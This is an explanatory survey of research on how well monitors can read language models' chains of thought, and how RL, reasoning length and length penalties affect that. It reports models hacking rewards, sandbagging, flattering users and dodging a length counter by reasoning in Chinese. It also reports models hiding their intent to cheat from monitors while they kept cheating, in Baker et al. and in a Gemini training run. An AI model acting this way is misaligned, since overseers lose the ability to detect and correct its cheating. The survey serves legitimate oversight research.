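Developers can use a monitor, usually another language model, to read a model's chain of thought for signs of misbehaviour such as cheating on a task. This works only if the chain of thought contains the relevant information in a form the monitor can understand. Researchers have measured how this property changes with RL, reasoning length and length penalties.

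### Monitorability and faithfulness

Monitorability is how accurately an observer can predict a stated property of a model's behaviour from its outputs, here mainly its chain of thought. Faithfulness is how accurately the chain of thought describes the computation that produced the answer. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with long multiplication. A model that knows 2 × 2 = 4 may leave that step out, which makes its working slightly unfaithful, but a monitor that also knows this fact can still follow the rest. Conversely, a chain of thought could contain everything relevant and still be useless to a monitor that can't understand it.

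Guan's team at OpenAI cares about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitorability. They argue that oversight does not require complete faithfulness, and that complete faithfulness is difficult or impossible to measure because nobody can observe the model's computation in the same terms as its text. Researchers who study faithfulness measure it indirectly, for example by testing whether the chain of thought helps someone predict what the model will do next.

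### Scoring with g-mean²

The usual score for monitorability is

$$g\text{-mean}^2 = \text{true positive rate} \times \text{true negative rate}.$$

Suppose a model cheats in 100 of 1,000 responses. If a monitor flags 80 of the cheating responses and clears 810 of the other 900, its true positive rate is 0.8 and its true negative rate is 0.9, so its score, the product of the two, is 0.72. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right 90% of the time but score zero. One that flagged everything would also score zero, and flagging at random scores at most 0.25.

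Many tests plant a cue in the prompt, such as a hint that points to a wrong answer, and check whether the monitor can tell that the cue influenced the model. The difficulty is that the model would sometimes have given the cued answer anyway, and nobody can tell which answers those are. Researchers therefore estimate how many there are. If the model gives the cued answer with probability $p_0$ without the cue and $p_1$ with it, the cue is responsible for at least a share $(p_1-p_0)/p_1$ of the cued answers. A monitor that flags a share $f$ of them gets a true positive rate of

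$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{f}{(p_1-p_0)/p_1}\right).$$

The true negative rate is the geometric mean of two rates, one for responses without the cue and one for responses in which the model saw the cue but gave a different answer.

For example, a cue might raise the share of cued answers from 20% to 60%, so it caused at least two-thirds of them. If the monitor flags half of the cued answers, its true positive rate is 0.75. If it raises no false alarms without the cue, and flags 10% of the responses where the cue was present but not followed, its combined true negative rate is about 0.95 and the score is 0.71. For cued answers, the formula uses only the share that the monitor flags, so the score doesn't show whether the cue caused those particular answers.

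### Longer reasoning and more RL

The broadest measurements come from OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, which OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises. OpenAI built 13 evaluations with 24 environments. Some plant cues, some test for which of a few possible methods a model used to solve a problem, and others test for measurable behaviour, such as exploiting a flaw in a coding test. In almost every setting, monitors that read the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only actions and final answers. Most of the leading models were fairly easy to monitor, though scores were very low on one test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in moral judgements.

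Models were more monitorable at higher effort settings, where they reasoned for longer. This suggests that length helps, though the result could also reflect other changes the setting makes. A longer chain of thought has more room to mention what influenced the answer. False alarms lower the monitorability score, so longer reasoning doesn't automatically score higher. But tests with planted cues count only the questions on which the cue seems to change the answer, and a model that reasons for longer may resist some cues. The scores at low and high effort may therefore cover somewhat different questions.

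Another of OpenAI's experiments avoids some of these problems. After a model had answered, the researchers asked it a follow-up question, such as whether it had used the hint meaningfully, and added the new chain of thought to what the monitor saw. Monitorability generally improved, especially at low effort, and improved further when they asked repeatedly. The added text can't have changed the original answer, so the gain must come from the information it gives the monitor. Showing the monitor only the model's reply to the follow-up helped less, which suggests that the models' reasoning revealed more than their replies did. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary.

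OpenAI also measured monitorability during two of its large RL runs and found that it rose in the early steps, then changed little. The company had several reasons to expect a decline. Limits on length encourage a model to write less, the model may learn to avoid reasoning that tends to lead to low rewards, and random drift during training could make the text less informative. OpenAI concludes that RL at its current scale doesn't materially harm monitorability, but cautions that it has data from only two runs and that much larger ones might.

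RL often makes reasoning longer, and longer reasoning is easier to monitor, so these results don't separate the effect of RL from the effect of length. Suppose a run doubles a model's reasoning length while its monitorability score rises from 0.60 to 0.70. If the late checkpoint scored 0.60 when limited to the early checkpoint's reasoning length, the whole gain would be attributable to length. If it scored only 0.50, RL would have made the model harder to monitor at that length, and the longer reasoning would have more than offset the decline. A flat score later in training is ambiguous for the same reason.

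OpenAI's comparison of model sizes also shows that length isn't the only influence on how easily a model can be monitored. The company pretrained a family of models with compute that varied by a factor of about 100, then applied RL to each with the same data. A small model at high effort could nearly match a larger model at low effort on mathematics, science and programming while being easier to monitor. OpenAI suggests that a larger model can do more of its thinking in its internal activations, so less of it has to appear in writing. It trained each model only once, and one of them didn't fit the trend.

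A monitor also depends on the model not disguising its reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reports that the longer models reason, or the more RL they go through, the worse they get at following instructions about how to write their chains of thought.

### A false drop in monitorability

RL can also change the monitorability score by changing the behaviour the monitor looks for. In one of OpenAI's large runs, monitorability seemed to fall at later steps on a test of sandbagging (deliberately giving wrong answers to hide an ability). Guan and colleagues later traced the fall to noise. The model had largely stopped sandbagging but still made ordinary mistakes, and on some questions these were by chance more common when the prompt gave it a reason to sandbag. The formula counted those mistakes as sandbagging that the monitor had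 missed.

In their correction, the researchers use the first 60% of the 30 samples in each condition to check whether the prompt had a clear effect on a question, and calculate the score from the rest. From about step 600, fewer than 10% of questions passed this check, so the researchers no longer report a score for those steps. Other studies that compare checkpoints may have the same problem if RL makes models less responsive to the planted cues.

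### Gains that depend on the training data

Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) asked in *Monitorability as a Free Gift* whether the early rise happens in every RL run. They trained Qwen3-4B and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO for 800 steps on mathematics, programming, science, or instruction-following tasks that a program can check. The reward depended on the task and the format of the response, not on whether a monitor could read the reasoning. Most tests included a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion or a line of code that seemed to come from the grading software. The table gives the gain in g-mean², averaged over the two models.

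| Training data | Gain within 300 steps | Further gain by step 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | +0.17 | +0.03 |
| All four types | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| All except instruction following | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Programming | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Mathematics | +0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | +0.06 | 0.00 |

The early figures overstate the gain in monitorability because they compare the starting model with the best checkpoint from the first 300 steps. Picking the best of several noisy measurements produces an apparent gain even when nothing has changed, and later gains are measured against that peak. The differences between kinds of training data are more informative. Training on science data made Qwen3-4B slightly less monitorable on science questions and much less monitorable on programming and sandbagging tests, with the same algorithm and number of steps as the other runs. The amount of RL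 therefore predicts monitorability poorly unless the data stay the same.

Instruction-following data also helped when it came last. Xiong and colleagues trained models for 600 steps on the other three types of data, then for 600 on instruction-following data. The best average score for Qwen3-4B was 0.64, compared with 0.54 for 800 steps without instruction-following data. For the smaller model, the corresponding scores were 0.57 and 0.42. Checkpoints that did better on the tasks were not reliably easier to monitor, and in some domains they were harder to monitor.

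Checkpoints with less random responses tended to have higher monitorability scores, as did checkpoints whose reasoning and answers drew more heavily on the prompt, as measured by the model's attention weights. Scores tended to be lower when the answer attended more to the reasoning. Xiong and colleagues warn that this pattern could create a false sense of monitorability. The cues are in the prompt, so a model that attends closely to the prompt may mention them often, even if its answer depends little on the reasoning that mentions them.

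As a check, they changed the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and tested whether the final answer changed to match. For Qwen3-4B, checkpoints that did well on this test also had high g-mean² scores on most tasks. The two measures agreed less reliably for the 1.5-billion-parameter model outside mathematics.

### A longer limit in training

Xiong and colleagues also trained the smaller model for 400 steps on mathematics with three limits on response length. The table shows its g-mean² scores.

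| Limit in training | Mathematics | Programming | Science | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| 6,144 tokens | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The longer limits slightly improved accuracy but reduced monitorability. Xiong and colleagues suggest that training with longer limits encourages diffuse or repetitive reasoning, which is harder for a monitor to follow.

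This result may not contradict OpenAI's finding that longer reasoning is easier to monitor, because the two experiments changed different things. OpenAI varied the effort setting of finished models, whereas each limit in this experiment produced a model with different weights. Training with a longer limit could make a model harder to monitor at any given length, even if every model is easier to monitor when it writes more. Testing all three models at several reasoning lengths would show whether this happened.

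The evidence for the effect is limited because it comes from one small model and one type of training data. The difficulty of the training problems affected monitorability more than the limit did. Average monitorability was 0.39 after training on easy problems and 0.21 after training on hard ones, perhaps because the model solved too few of the hard ones to learn consistent habits.

### Length pressure and faithfulness

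The October 2026 study by Lewis-Lim and colleagues is the most direct test of what happens when training shortens the reasoning. They trained Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and Olmo3-7B on mathematics with ThinkPrune's hard cap, Kimi k1.5's group-relative reward or L1's requested lengths. They tested the L1 models at targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, for a total of five settings per model and 15 in all.

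To measure faithfulness, they used seven decision-making tasks, such as judging from a short description whether a patient has diabetes. Three other language models saw the question and the tested model's answer, and had to predict its answer about a similar patient. They did this once without the chain of thought and once with it. If their accuracies are $a_{\text{no}}$ and $a_{\text{cot}}$, faithfulness is the share of the possible improvement that the chain of thought provided:

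$$\frac{a_{\text{cot}} - a_{\text{no}}}{1 - a_{\text{no}}}.$$

For the original Olmo3-7B, the chain of thought raised accuracy from 64.2% to 77.9%, which is 38% of the largest possible gain (13.7 of 35.8 points).

Inconsistent answers limit this score, whatever the reasoning contains. If a model answers yes to a question 60% of the time, nobody can predict its answer correctly more than 60% of the time. Lewis-Lim and colleagues therefore sampled ten answers to each question and measured consistency as the share that matched the most common answer. The table gives faithfulness first and consistency second.

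| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 29.8%, 90.9% | 32.7%, 89.1% | 38.4%, 91.9% |
| Hard cap | 29.6%, 91.3% | 29.0%, 87.9% | 38.5%, 91.5% |
| Group-relative reward | 33.1%, 90.9% | 23.0%, 84.9% | 29.7%, 88.8% |
| L1, 512 tokens | 30.6%, 89.4% | 24.6%, 88.0% | 21.5%, 84.7% |
| L1, 1,000 tokens | 26.4%, 89.3% | 24.3%, 87.1% | 21.3%, 84.4% |
| L1, 3,000 tokens | 25.3%, 87.8% | 26.4%, 86.2% | 20.3%, 83.2% |

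Faithfulness fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. The change in faithfulness correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46). Lewis-Lim and colleagues also calculated a ceiling, the score a perfect predictor would get by always guessing the model's most common answer. The fall in this ceiling accounted for more than half of the lost faithfulness in eight of the 11 settings, assuming the reasoning would otherwise have stayed equally informative relative to the ceiling.

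On the diabetes task, for example, the original Olmo3-7B based its answers almost entirely on the patient's glucose level, and its reasoning named glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training with a target of 1,000 tokens, its reasoning still presented glucose as the main risk, but the model now answered yes for about half of the patients with borderline glucose and a quarter of those with normal glucose. Consistency on this task fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and faithfulness from 76.7% to 11.8%. In other cases, training made answers more predictable. On a bank customer task, L1 training raised Qwen3-4B's consistency from 74.7% to at least 83% and its faithfulness by around 20 points.

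The reasoning itself also became less informative when the model's answer changed from one patient to the next. Even before training, reading the original chain of thought lowered the accuracy of predictions in these cases by two to three points. In one example, Olmo3-7B considered a patient's low genetic risk, set it aside and settled on glucose. All three predictors then expected the same answer for a patient with medium genetic risk, but the model changed its answer. Training reduced accuracy in such cases by a further three to eight points in 10 of the 15 settings.

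The L1 results help separate the effect of length from that of policy, because the three length targets use the same weights. On general-knowledge questions, Qwen3-8B averaged 235 tokens with the shortest target and 1,438 with the longest, so the targets changed its length. Yet on the decision-making tasks it was less faithful with the longest target than with the shortest. With the longest target, Qwen3-4B wrote nearly as much on the general-knowledge questions as the original model (2,032 tokens against 2,221), but was six points less faithful on the decision-making tasks. The lengths may not match as closely on those tasks, but these results suggest that most of the loss of faithfulness is a policy effect, and that asking an L1-trained model to reason for longer wouldn't restore it.

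### Length pressure and monitorability

Monitorability held up better. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested it with two kinds of cue, using a DeepSeek V4 model as the monitor. In the sycophancy test, the model learned about a user's opinions from a short profile or from material such as emails, then helped with a related decision. In the medical test, a sentence added to an exam question claimed that colleagues or most doctors favoured a particular wrong answer.

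On sycophancy, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, although some chains of thought were 70% shorter. Even the shortest usually began by summarizing the user's profile and connected the answer to the user's views. This takes only a sentence, so a model can cut most of its reasoning and still reveal that the user's views influenced its answer.

On the medical questions, most settings lost 0.1 or less, but L1 with a target of 512 tokens lost more than 0.2 on all three models. Qwen3-4B fell from 0.87 to 0.62. It lost less at 1,000 tokens and little at 3,000, where its reasoning was about as long as the original's. The weights were the same at all three targets, so this loss, unlike the loss of faithfulness, seems to come mainly from the shorter reasoning, though the instruction to be brief may also have contributed.

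Token count alone doesn't predict the loss of monitorability across models. With its 512-token target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer chains of thought than Qwen3-8B trained with the cap, but it scored 0.49 compared with 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. The drop correlated at 0.68 with how much training had shortened the reasoning relative to the original model. A minimum length that keeps one model monitorable may therefore be too short for another. Heavy shortening may also mean that training changed the policy a lot in other ways, which could explain part of the correlation between models.

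The shortened reasoning hid the influence of the medical cues in two ways. Sometimes it left the cue out: the monitor judged that Qwen3-8B had ignored the cue in 40% of the responses that gave the cued answer, up from 6% for the original model. Qwen3-4B more often mentioned the cue but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion it had reached on medical grounds, and the share of such responses rose from 11% to 37%. The scoring counts these as undetected influence, but the cue is still visible in the text, so a stricter monitor might catch some of them.

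The settings that reduced monitorability the most also performed badly in other ways. With L1's 512-token target, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 89% to 69%. The group-relative reward kept accuracy at 90% while cutting average reasoning length on the same problems from 5,497 tokens to 893, so a developer would have little reason to choose the L1 setting. Monitorability doesn't measure how often a model follows a cue. Training made none of the models noticeably more sycophantic, but it made Olmo3-7B and Qwen3-4B more likely to follow some of the medical cues. With the group-relative reward, the effect of one cue on Olmo3-7B's answers rose by about 15 percentage points.

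Lewis-Lim and colleagues didn't test models that act over many steps with tools, where hidden misbehaviour could do the most harm. Even the 32-billion-parameter models they tried couldn't complete such tasks reliably enough to evaluate.

### Penalties on length and penalties on content

Two other studies of length penalties disagree, according to the summary by Lewis-Lim and colleagues. MacDermott and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning under Pressure*, found that a penalty on the number of words had no consistent effect on monitorability. Some models did learn to avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese, which has no spaces between words, so a counter that relied on spaces would greatly underestimate the length. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict*, predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability and confirmed this in toy tasks that penalized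 length above a threshold. The disagreement is less surprising given that the effect in Lewis-Lim and colleagues' own experiments depended on the kind of cue and the amount of shortening.

A length penalty applies to all words equally, so it discourages an admission of cheating only to the extent that the admission adds length. Penalising the content of the reasoning discourages the very words that a monitor needs. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that models penalised for thinking about exploiting flaws in their tests learned to hide the intention and kept exploiting the flaws.

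Google reported a similar case in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and didn't contribute to any released model. By the end, words related to hacking (getting the reward without properly doing the task) appeared 61% less often in the reasoning, but features of the solutions that suggest hacking were 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

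If those features track the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled while openly discussed ones fell by only about a tenth. A monitor that depended on the model mentioning a hack could have caught at most 89% of hacks at the start of the run and 64% at the end. In a comparable run that hid the reasoning from the part of training that applied the penalty, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty on the reasoning is a much more likely cause of the change than RL in general. Someone who tracked only the model's words during the penalised run would have concluded that it was learning to cheat less.
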